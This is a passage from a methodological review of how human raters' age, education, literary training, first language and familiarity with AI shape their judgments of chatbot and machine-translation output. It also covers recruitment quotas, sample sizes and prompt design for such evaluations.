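| Pei and Jurgens, offensiveness | Human comments | Ages 60–64 gave the highest ratings | No significant difference between men and women | No significant effect |
| Biester and colleagues | Human text | Not analysed | A clear difference in one of four datasets | Not analysed |
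| Mohammadi and colleagues | Human tweets | No significant effect | No significant effect | High-school group less likely to label tweets sexist |

An evaluator can reasonably expect gender to have a small effect, but the evidence comes mostly from ratings of human-written text. A trait that hardly affects how people rate old emails might still affect how they respond to a chatbot's flattery or long answers. Mohammadi and colleagues themselves cite PRISM, a 2024 dataset of chatbot ratings, as evidence that both age and gender affect such ratings. A modest difference can also fail to reach statistical significance, especially in a small study.

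### Literary training

Training in a craft can affect ratings far more than a degree does. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment on imitated authors, the 131 lay judges were all college-educated, but their panels chose the human text over prompted AI text in only 44.0% of pairs, while the expert panels chose it in 82.7%. General schooling is unlikely to explain this 39-point gap, since both groups were educated.

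The gap between individual experts and lay judges was probably smaller than the gap between panels, because three experts or five lay judges decided each pair by majority vote, which magnifies a preference. If each expert had a 73.5% chance of choosing the human text in every pair, panels of three would choose it about 82.7% of the time. Lay panels of five would choose it 44.0% of the time if each judge had a 46.8% chance. The individual gap would then be about 27 points. Some pairs are more clear-cut than others, which weakens the magnification, so the true gap is probably between 27 and 39 points.

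The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On writing quality, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay judges. The lay panels' slight preference for prompted AI text was therefore an average of very mixed opinions.

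The judges' written reasons help explain the difference. Lay judges often chose the passage that flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence structure. They also marked down passages that over-explained the characters' feelings.

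Asked which passage was closer to the original author's style, expert panels chose the human writer's passage over the prompted AI's in 72.0% of cases, and lay panels did so in 52.7%. After fine-tuning, about 80% of panels in both groups chose the AI's passage. As with quality, the judges' expertise mattered much less once the AI text had improved.

The gap could also have causes other than literary training. The experts were all between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, while the lay judges came from the United States and Britain. The experts had also practiced the task by writing passages for the same assignments. The AI models date from 2024, so the 82.7% is a poor guide to how experts would judge a current model.

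Readers with literary training sometimes rate AI writing above human writing. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 6 essays by school students and 24 by AI models. On a 100-point rubric, the AI essays averaged 71.8 and the school students' essays 53.4. Spelling and an appropriately formal tone accounted for 45% of that gap. The school students' essays scored higher for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, although the three readers agreed only weakly on those criteria.

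This study had no untrained readers for comparison, and its human writers were schoolchildren rather than graduates of writing programmes. But it shows how much scores can depend on the rubric, because the same three readers would have given the AI essays a smaller lead if creativity had counted for more and spelling for less.

### The dispute over how much demographics explain

Researchers disagree about whether differences like these are large enough to matter. Pei and Jurgens conclude from POPQUORN that evaluators should collect labels from a demographically balanced pool. Others point out that people of the same age, gender and education often disagree, so these traits are of little use in predicting how a given person will rate a text.

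The usual measure is the share of variance explained, which is how much of the total variation between ratings is associated with a trait. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that raters' characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in ten datasets of subjective judgments, while differences between the texts explained up to 70%. In a US political survey, by contrast, people's characteristics explained more than 70% of the variance in their answers. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites another analysis of eight datasets, in which age, gender, education, income, location and politics together explained only a limited part of the differences between raters.

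Mohammadi and colleagues put the demographic share of variance in sexism labels at 8%, but that figure represents random error alone. They estimated the variance between tweets at 33.72, between raters at 5.54 and between languages at 0.30. These make up 92.3% of the total, and the researchers attributed the remaining 8% to demographics and random error. In this kind of model, however, the remainder is a fixed constant (π²/3, or about 3.29) that would be the same size if demographics had no effect. Their estimates do support the broader conclusion that the content of a tweet matters far more than who reads it.

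In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's language model Llama 3 to predict individual ratings, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number for the rater.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that when the model had already trained on other ratings by the same people, their demographics improved its predictions, but their ID numbers improved them much more. For new people, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. They traced the gain for people already in the training data mainly to raters with a unique combination of traits, which identified them individually, as an ID number would. Only one of the five tasks, on the safety of chatbot conversations, involved AI text. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that a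 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that demographics did improve predictions.

Two of the five tasks used the POPQUORN ratings, so knowing a rater's group barely helped predict new raters' scores even though the same data showed significant differences between groups. Both results can be true because a difference of 0.14 points in a group's average will rarely change the most likely rating for one person on a five-point scale. But the POPQUORN differences may also partly reflect the particular people in each group, in which case they would disappear with new raters. The prediction test cannot distinguish a small real difference from one due to chance.

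### How a small effect can change a ranking

Defenders of demographic balance can reply that evaluators need an accurate average, which a trait can shift even if it explains little about individual raters. In the earlier example of two age groups, correcting the age mix changed the winner, although age explained only 2.6% of the variance in the pool's votes. Guessing that every rater would choose A would be right 56% of the time, and knowing each rater's age would raise this to only 60%.

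The general relationship is simple when two groups are the same size and the overall vote is close to even:

share of variance explained ≈ (gap between the groups)²

A gap of 10 percentage points is 0.1 as a proportion, and its square is 0.01, or 1%. The table also shows how much a 40-point skew would change the score.

| Gap between the groups | Variance explained | Change in score from a 40-point skew |
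|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25% | 2 points |
| 10 points | 1% | 4 points |
| 20 points | 4% | 8 points |

With a 10-point gap between rater groups, a system that wins 52% of comparisons in the rater pool could win only 48% in the target population. A trait that explains 1% of the variance can therefore reverse a close result, but not one of 60% to 40%.

The reply shows that small effects can matter, but not that they do in a given evaluation. The shares of variance, 1.4% to 10.6%, come from ratings of single texts and combine several traits. If they came from votes between two systems, they would correspond to gaps of about 12 to 33 points. Much of the variance could be differences in how harshly people rate overall, which cancel when the same people rate every system. To tell whether a ranking is at risk, an evaluator needs to know how often each group prefers one system to another.

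Sexism labels differ more by rater education on borderline tweets than on average. For a tweet that a rater with a bachelor's degree would label sexist half the time, the model's estimate for a similar rater with a high-school education is 39%. Most tweets were not borderline, so the average difference across all tweets is roughly 3 percentage points. At that size, a 29-point surplus of graduates among the raters would change the overall share of tweets labeled sexist by less than one point.

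A large share of explained variance can also mislead, since the effects behind it may be small. Petrova and colleagues checked whether age affected tie rates differently in different ethnic groups. In the United States, the largest of these combined effects was only 2.0 percentage points, but together they explained 41% of the variance in tie rates between groups because the rates varied so little.

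### Age or familiarity with AI

The age differences in HUMAINE might be due to differences in experience with chatbots. Suppose that regular users prefer system A in 60% of comparisons and everyone else prefers it in 40%, whatever their age. If 80% of people under 35 are regular users but only 30% of older people are, the younger group will prefer A in 56% of comparisons and the older group in 46%. The two groups would differ by 10 points even though age itself had no effect.

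Weighting ratings by age may not make them representative, because older people who take paid online tasks may use chatbots more than others their age. If 60% of the older raters in the pool are regular users, they will prefer A in 52% of comparisons, but the true figure for older people in general is 46%. Giving the older raters more weight would not correct this difference, so an evaluator would need to recruit or weight by AI use as well as age.

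Some evidence suggests that experience can matter more than demographics. Experience of therapy predicted ratings of mental health answers, but age, gender and education did not. In an experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, frequent users of language models recognised AI text much better than non-users, though this tested detection, not preference. Neither result shows that familiarity caused the age differences in HUMAINE.

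Evaluators can find out most directly by asking raters, before they judge any text, how often they use AI tools and for what. They can then compare older and younger people with the same level of use. If the age gap disappears, familiarity is the more likely explanation. If it remains, other differences between the age groups matter, perhaps including the topics they choose. Giving everyone the same prompts would rule out an effect of topic choice.

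Separating the effect of age from that of AI use requires enough older people who use AI often and enough younger people who hardly use it, and an ordinary sample may contain few of either. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected the right kind of data, recording familiarity with language models alongside age, gender and education, but it had only 115 participants, of whom seven were aged 35–44. Splitting those seven by how often they used AI would leave too few people in each group to compare.

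An experiment could give stronger evidence about whether experience with chatbots changes preferences. Researchers could recruit inexperienced people of all ages, randomly assign half of them to use chatbots regularly for several weeks, and then ask everyone to judge the same saved conversations. If the older and younger people who had gained experience still disagreed as much as before, familiarity would be a poor explanation for the age gap.

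## What a rater's first language does to ratings

Evaluators often ask for "native speakers", and readers may take the phrase to mean that the raters knew the language well. The phrase combines four traits: first language (the one a person learned in early childhood), current proficiency, national or regional variety, and reading experience, including how much AI text the person has read. A lawyer in Lagos might speak Yoruba as a first language, read English better than most people in London, write Nigerian English, and have read thousands of contracts but hardly any fiction. It would be hard to predict how that lawyer would rate a chatbot's answer from the label "non-native speaker" alone.

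### How each trait could change a score

A rater's proficiency in English matters most for scores on correctness and fluency. A rater with weak English may overlook a wrong preposition, or misread a sentence and mark down a correct answer. Among highly proficient raters, first language could still affect scores for naturalness. Germans say "strong rain" (*starker Regen*), so a German rater might accept that phrase in an English story where a native English speaker would expect "heavy rain".

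The national variety of a language that raters speak affects what sounds natural to them, and sometimes what looks correct. In Indian English, "please revert" is an ordinary way to ask for a reply, but an American may read it as a mistake. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers were to give the top fluency score to text that read as if a proficient native speaker had written it. If that rubric were used for English, each rater would have to decide which native speakers to imagine. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two dialects of Oshiwambo, a Namibian language, assigns a separate group of 5–10 native speakers to each dialect.

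Reading experience is more likely to affect preference. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may be tired of phrases that a newcomer finds elegant.

Evaluators can ask raters about their fluency as well as their first language, because a yes-or-no question about being a native speaker would group advanced learners with beginners. *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), which compared native speakers with language learners, surveyed participants on their language background, learning experience and self-rated fluency, and on whether they were more familiar with colloquial or formal texts.

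### Labeling and rating in a second language

Raters' proficiency in a language affects how accurately they label it. In *Rethinking Annotation*, native speakers labeled an average of 8.5 out of 10 questions correctly, while language learners with access to translations averaged 7.3. The learners also took about 6.5 minutes, compared with 4 for native speakers.

Raters may agree less about fluency when they read in a second language. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two raters per country scored generated stories in their native language and in English. The two Indonesian raters' fluency scores had a correlation of 0.8 for stories in Indonesian. For English stories, correlations on fluency and coherence were as low as 0.2 for the Indonesian pair and 0.0 for the Egyptian pair, though the Chinese pair still agreed moderately to strongly. The researchers suggest differences in dialect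 and style as one cause. With only two raters per country, individual taste could explain much of this. A correlation can also be low because both raters gave nearly every story the same high score.

First language may also affect what people consider abusive. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. Both language groups had labeled the same comments. For each group, they trained 20 classifiers (small models that learn to assign labels) and tested how well these reproduced other labels. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when a classifier finds most attacks and raises few false alarms.

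| Labels used for training | Average F1 on labels from a mixed group |
|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.816 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.764 |
| Under 30 | 0.863 |
| Over 30 | 0.883 |
| High school or less | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.839 |

The differences by first language, age and education were statistically significant, but the difference between men and women was not. However, the 20 classifiers for each group were trained on the same comments, with ratings from overlapping sets of raters. The tests therefore show that repeating the training gives a similar difference, but they don't show that new raters would give one.

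Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native speakers are generally better at identifying personal attacks, but the result could be explained equally well if native speakers are stricter. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that native English speakers rated 5.1% more comments as toxic than non-native speakers did. A classifier trained on labels with more attacks will usually flag more comments, which can raise its F1 even if the labels are no more accurate. The classifiers trained on native speakers' labels did find more of the attacks in every test set. Non-native raters also agreed with one another slightly more than native raters did, which would be odd if they were just worse at the task.

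Raters can also give a text lower scores for other qualities when it sounds foreign. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), people rated emails by learners of Japanese lower than emails by native speakers by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for status and 0.49 for solidarity, a scale for warmth and closeness. People wrote these emails, but slightly unnatural AI text could also get lower scores, and only from raters who notice that it is unnatural.

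### Recognising AI text

In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) asked six people whether answers to questions on Reddit came from a person or from ChatGPT. All six were proficient in English and had a background in language technology. Four also judged abstracts of research papers.

| Annotator | First language | Accuracy on Reddit answers | Accuracy on abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese | 76.5% | 60% |
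| 4 | Chinese | 93.8% | 80% |
| 2 | Russian | 88.2% | 84% |
| 6 | Russian | 94.1% | — |
| 5 | Bulgarian | 41.2% | — |
| 3 | English | 68.8% | 64% |

The native English speaker came fifth out of six on the Reddit answers. One Chinese speaker scored 17 points higher than the other on the answers and 20 points higher on the abstracts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher-scoring Chinese speaker may have understood language models better. They add that annotator 6, who had the highest score, was very familiar with how such models generate text.

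They also conclude that detecting ChatGPT's text is especially hard for non-native speakers who don't know how it typically writes, citing annotators 1, 3 and 5 as examples. But annotator 3 was the native English speaker, and the three were simply the lowest scorers on the Reddit answers.

All these figures rest on very few judgments. The two Chinese speakers got 13 of 17 and 15 of 16 Reddit answers right, a difference that chance could easily produce. With the abstracts included, they got 28 of 42 and 35 of 41 right, which suggests a real difference but isn't strong evidence of one.

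The experiment by Russell and colleagues, which used only native English speakers as annotators, is better evidence that familiarity with language models matters. The annotators with little experience of these models relied on misleading clues. They treated any "fancy" word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which tested native-speaking experts in several languages, names both proficiency and familiarity with AI as likely influences.

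### Native, bilingual and professional raters of translations

Researchers have compared different kinds of raters most thoroughly in machine translation. Raters who know only the target language can judge whether a translation reads well or compare it with a human translation, but they need to know the source language to check it against the original. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) warns that evaluators can assume that native speakers are competent in the target language, but not that they are competent in the source language.

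Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, kept first language constant by using only native speakers of the target language as raters. Some were crowd workers and others were professional translators. Both groups scored news translations from 0 to 6. The table gives four of the ten English-to-German results.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
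| Highest-rated human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Lowest-rated human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers were more lenient than the professionals in every row, especially towards machine translations. They rated the best machine translation 0.07 points above the weakest human one, whereas the professionals rated it 0.37 points below. If the two groups' ratings were pooled, the human translation would score higher once professionals supplied more than about 16% of them. For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation.

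The crowd workers may have been less careful as well as less trained, and careless rating also brings all the scores closer together. Whatever the cause, requiring native speakers was not enough to get the professionals' ranking.

Bilingual raters without training in translation may also miss differences between human and machine translations. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their Chinese-to-English system matched human translators, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank some of the same translations, and converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill. The professionals' rankings put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's, while the researchers' put it 0.38 points ahead, which was not a significant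 difference.

All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, whereas one of the professionals was a native English speaker, so the two groups differed somewhat in first language as well as in training. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) used a better comparison group. Its non-translators were native speakers of the target language and had at least C1 proficiency (the second-highest of six levels on the common European scale) in the source language.

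Toral's results differed by language pair:

- From English into Russian, translators and non-translators both preferred the human translation.
- From English into German, non-translators leaned towards the machine (42% to 37%) and translators slightly towards the human (37% to 35%), but neither preference was statistically significant.
- From German into English, the only non-translator preferred the machine to one of the human translations by 66% to 19%, while both translators preferred the human one.

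Only three to six people judged each language pair, so one person's taste could have a large effect on the scores. The results still suggest that translation training matters more in some comparisons than in others, even when raters know both languages well.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a larger comparison, across 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did for both fluency and adequacy (how well a translation preserves the meaning). The Conference on Machine Translation, whose annual contest had often relied on crowd workers to rate translations into English, has since given priority to professional translators, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

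More recent studies also find that native speakers can disagree sharply. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people scored 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. A linguist and a native-speaking researcher agreed well, with a kappa of about 0.67. An untrained native speaker and the same researcher hardly agreed beyond chance (0.00 for adequacy and 0.02 for fluency). Their average scores were within 0.3 points of each other, so reporting only the averages would have hidden the disagreement. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement still varies substantially between language pairs, subject areas and annotation schemes.

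Professional translators are a sensible choice for checking a translation's accuracy, but they may not be a good guide to which version ordinary readers would enjoy, for the same reason that trained writers were a poor guide to lay readers' taste in imitated fiction.

### The word-overuse experiment

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. One popular explanation is that many of the workers who rate answers for AI companies live in Africa, where these words may be more common in English. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a news report of Nigerians criticising the American writer Paul Graham for claiming that only ChatGPT used "delve".

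In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested one part of this explanation, that raters prefer text containing the overused words. To list words that training on human feedback might have encouraged, they first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, each from its halfway point. One version had been trained on human preferences and the other had not. The version trained on preferences used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other. It had also received other kinds of training, so the comparison cannot prove that human feedback caused the difference, though Juzek and Ward consider it the most plausible cause.

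Juzek and Ward then had the trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions that were too short or too long, and any that contained one of 21 notorious AI words. They excluded "delve", for example, because readers had begun to react against it. From the remaining 8,710 versions, they built 30 pairs with similar content and length. In each pair, one version had many of the words on their list and the other had few.

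Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries where English is an official or widely used language, because companies often hire feedback workers in such countries. About 90% of the participants were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. Juzek and Ward asked each person to choose the better version in 20 pairs, plus five pairs that checked attention, effort or language proficiency. They excluded 187 people (46.8%), mostly for failing the attention checks, which left 4,039 choices.

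Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each participant made about 19. Their second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but its published significance test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes an even split.

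Participants chose the version heavy in overused words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern after collecting the data and suggest that the word may have stood out.

Even a clear preference would not show that African English caused it, because the experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere. British or American participants might have chosen the same versions just as often. Juzek and Ward leave several explanations open, including age, location, dialect and the task. Young people may like words that were already becoming more common, and people skimming an unfamiliar medical text may treat formal vocabulary as a sign of quality.

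To test the regional explanation, researchers would need to show the same pairs to people of similar age and education in several countries, and ask which variety of English each person uses. If Nigerian participants preferred the listed words and comparable Americans did not, dialect would be a more plausible explanation. With a second group as large and variable as the first, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 percentage points or more. To test "delve", they would need pairs that contain it.

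### When raters write their own prompts

In Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE, raters write the prompts that the models answer. A rater's English can therefore change a score even if they have the same taste as other raters, because how well a prompt is written may affect the answer.

For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. Most participants rated their own English as C1 or C2, the top two levels. For classification tasks, participants knew the answer a model should give and wrote a prompt meant to produce it. The researchers then gave the prompts to five models.

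On questions with an objectively correct answer, no model's accuracy differed by more than about a point between native and non-native speakers. GPT-4o was 94% accurate for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. Models were better at inferring the rating a food review was meant to convey when a non-native speaker had written it, because they more often overestimated how positive native speakers meant to be. GPT-4o scored 84% on non-native speakers' reviews and 77% on native speakers' reviews.

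For longer texts, such as stories and paraphrases, the models also scored slightly better overall with non-native speakers' prompts. But the score measured how closely each answer matched the answer to the original prompt, not how good it was. Non-native speakers had kept closer to the original wording when paraphrasing, which may have raised the scores for their prompts.

Telling a model about the writer sometimes had a much larger effect. When Reusens and colleagues correctly told Claude 3 Sonnet whether each writer was a native speaker, its accuracy on objective questions was 88% for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers. When they reversed the labels, its accuracy was 63% for native speakers and 87% for non-native speakers. Most of the gap therefore came from the label rather than the quality of the English. Sonnet also answered some writers labelled non-native in Spanish, French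 or Indonesian. These models are old, and newer ones may react differently.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens studied a wider range of fluency in *Lost in Translation* (2026). They used a language model to translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English of varying quality, then tested 34 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts. They scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). A one-point improvement in one of these qualities was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

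The models mostly corrected spelling and grammar in their answers, but poorly organised prompts tended to produce less organised answers. Non-native speakers wrote none of the English prompts. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human annotators. The results show that prompt quality can matter, but not how much it matters for any real group of raters.

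Weak prompts can change a ranking only if some systems handle them better than others. Reusens and colleagues' food reviews provide a small example. GPT-4o and Sonnet tied at 77% on reviews by native speakers, but GPT-4o led by 84% to 79% on reviews by non-native speakers. A larger share of non-native writers would therefore increase GPT-4o's lead on this task, before any rater expressed a preference.

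When raters write their own prompts, native and non-native speakers could give different ratings because their tastes differ or because they received different answers. To find out which, an evaluator can collect prompts from both groups, save the models' answers and have both groups judge all of them. If both groups prefer one system on native speakers' prompts and another on non-native speakers' prompts, the prompts explain the difference. If the groups disagree about the same answers, the difference comes from how they judge, and the evaluator can then check whether it remains among raters with similar proficiency and experience of AI.

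## Recruiting raters so that skew does less harm

An evaluator who wants a particular mix of raters can set quotas for how many people to recruit from each group. Without quotas, a crowd platform fills most places with whoever is online when the study opens. *Using chills-inducing music to augment self-transcendence, emotional breakthrough, and psychological insight* warns that launch time alone can change the make-up of a Prolific sample. A platform's membership can also shift. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) mention in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that Prolific's demographics became distorted after a blogger promoted it in July 2021 to an audience of mostly young women.

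### Which traits to set quotas on

For general-purpose chatbots, age is the best trait to set a quota for, because the evidence that it affects rankings is the strongest. Education comes next because paid pools contain so many graduates, although the evidence that a degree changes which system people prefer is weak. A gender quota will probably barely change the score, but it takes almost no effort. Prolific can balance men and women automatically, while other traits require a separate copy of the study for each group, according to *Measuring Relationship Influences on Romantic Couples’ Cancer-Related Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

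Each added trait multiplies the number of groups to recruit. Three age bands, two genders, two levels of education and two levels of AI use make 24 groups. Most evaluators can realistically recruit by only two traits at once, perhaps age and AI use, and should monitor the others as the ratings come in.

Some quotas are impossible to fill. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tried to recruit adults of all ages from three crowd platforms and three survey panels, whose operators invite people from a standing list. Three of the 573 participants from the crowd platforms were aged 80 or over, compared with 94 of the 1,185 from the panels. On one crowd platform, the researchers could not find enough people over 70 and lowered the minimum age to 65. However, Cohen and colleagues cite a comparison in which the panel company Lucid provided more representative samples than Prolific but poorer data.

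Quotas should match each group's share of the target population when the goal is one overall score, but equal group sizes are better for comparing groups. Suppose 1,000 people each judge one pair of texts, and 10% of the population belongs to a minority group. With 100 minority raters and 900 others, the evaluator could reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it was at least about 15 percentage points. With 500 of each, the minimum falls to about 9 points, and weighting can later restore the population's shares in the overall score.

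### What PRISM found

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used both kinds of quota. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. For the United States and Britain, they recruited samples of at least 300 people matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies, because open recruitment would have drawn mostly Europeans and North Americans. They set quotas in these studies to get similar numbers of people from each region and to balance men and women where possible.

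Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the highest-rated model.

Their second case study used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants to examine whether different groups prefer different models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

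Chance may account for much of this, since these are the largest moves among 21 models and several regions. Random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models because they gave so few comparisons per pair. Six conversations with four answers each give at most 36 paired comparisons per person, so 100 people supply at most 3,600, or roughly 17 for each of the 210 possible pairs of models. The regions also represent fewer countries than their names suggest, since 94% of the Middle Eastern participants were from Israel.

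In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues examined who benefits when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew samples from the American and British participants, picked the model with the highest average rating in each sample, and checked how well that model suited the rest of the population. Some were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

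Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the United States, samples of men chose worse models for the population than representative samples of the same size did. Samples of White Americans chose models that were slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for non-White participants. An evaluator who checks only the overall average can therefore miss the harm done by a skewed pool.

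No model was participants' first choice more than half the time. The most popular one in the United States was chosen first 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model should not be expected to satisfy everyone. This is reasonable, but the other 55% of choices don't necessarily reflect lasting preferences for other models, because the same person might choose differently on another topic.

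PRISM's quotas removed only part of the skew. All participants spoke English, and 99% of the text was in English. The sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and PRISM did not match it to the census on education. An evaluator who needs the views of people without degrees would have to set a quota for them.

### Narrowing the pool instead

Some researchers try to limit the influence of demographics by recruiting from only one group. For this reason, in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) hired MTurk workers only in the United States. The workers compared answers that GPT-4 had deliberately written with flaws. They rated long answers with several major factual errors above short, correct ones, with Elo scores of 1025 and 970. Twenty experts with master's degrees preferred the short, correct answers, by 1029 to 892.

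A narrower pool makes ratings more uniform because it removes the differences between the included and excluded groups. For pairwise votes, the gain is usually small. If two groups of equal size differ by 10 percentage points in how often they prefer one text, group membership explains about 1% of the variance, so recruiting only one group reduces the number of votes needed by about 1%. The gain can be larger on rating scales if one group scores more harshly than the other.

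A result from a restricted pool of raters applies only to the kind of people in that pool. Wu and Aji also required more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%, so their finding applies to very experienced American MTurk workers. It is unknown whether Indian workers or occasional users would overlook the same errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which studied subjective labeling tasks, used an even narrower pool of people in the United States or Britain who spoke English as a first language and had attended college.

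Restricting the rater pool to a narrow group makes sense when the target population is narrow too, or when an experiment tests something else, such as the effect of a false author label. It doesn't suit a study that makes claims about what people in general prefer, because it hides differences that the evaluator ought to measure.

### How many raters per group

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether older and younger raters differ by 10 points in how often they prefer system A. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference. When votes are close to evenly split, each group needs

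n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 392 independent comparisons

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,570 comparisons per group, while a gap of 20 points takes 98.

In practice, votes are independent only if each person gives one. Most raters give several, and someone who likes brief answers will tend to choose them every time. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's votes are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than votes from different members of the group, and 1 if each person always votes the same way. If each person gives m votes, the evaluator must multiply the required number of independent votes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

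Wu and Aji's 377 workers gave an average of 14 judgments each. At that rate, detecting a 10-point gap would require the following.

| Intraclass correlation | Comparisons per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 647 | 47 |
| 0.10 | 902 | 65 |
| 0.20 | 1,411 | 101 |

A small pilot can give a rough value for ρ. If ρ is 0.10, recruiting 110 people for five comparisons each gives the same power with only 549 comparisons. More votes from the same people cannot fully replace new people. At that correlation, each group would need about 40 people even if each person cast unlimited votes.

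Judging more texts can't fully make up for having very few raters per language. *MENLO* (2025), which tests how native-like AI text sounds in 47 languages, had three annotators per language from an outside vendor. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.10, three people can never supply more information than 30 independent ratings, however many texts they judge.

The figure of 392 is for one pair of systems and one pair of groups. A Bradley-Terry model can combine evidence from many pairs, but if an evaluator ranks 20 systems in six groups, some ranks will probably still differ between groups by chance.

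### Fixed or self-chosen prompts

Letting raters choose their own prompts is more realistic but, as in HUMAINE, it mixes differences in topic with differences in taste. PRISM's participants chose their own topics within three types of conversation: unguided, about their values, or about something controversial. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Topics also affected the models' ranking. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues balanced the three types before comparing groups, but people could still discuss different topics within each type.

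Fixed prompts remove this problem, but the evaluator then decides which questions matter and may choose ones that some groups would never ask. Raters may also judge advice less carefully when it's about somebody else's problem.

Having each rater write a few prompts and also judge a shared set avoids much of this. The shared set should preferably be sampled from prompts written by earlier raters in every group. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Zhang and colleagues also had the model generate deliberately varied answers, because ordinary ones were often too similar to reveal differences in preference.

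### Scales or pairwise comparisons

Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because it records how strongly someone prefers an answer. Ratings can also be turned into rankings, but not the other way round. The slider stored a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that earlier scores would not influence later ones.

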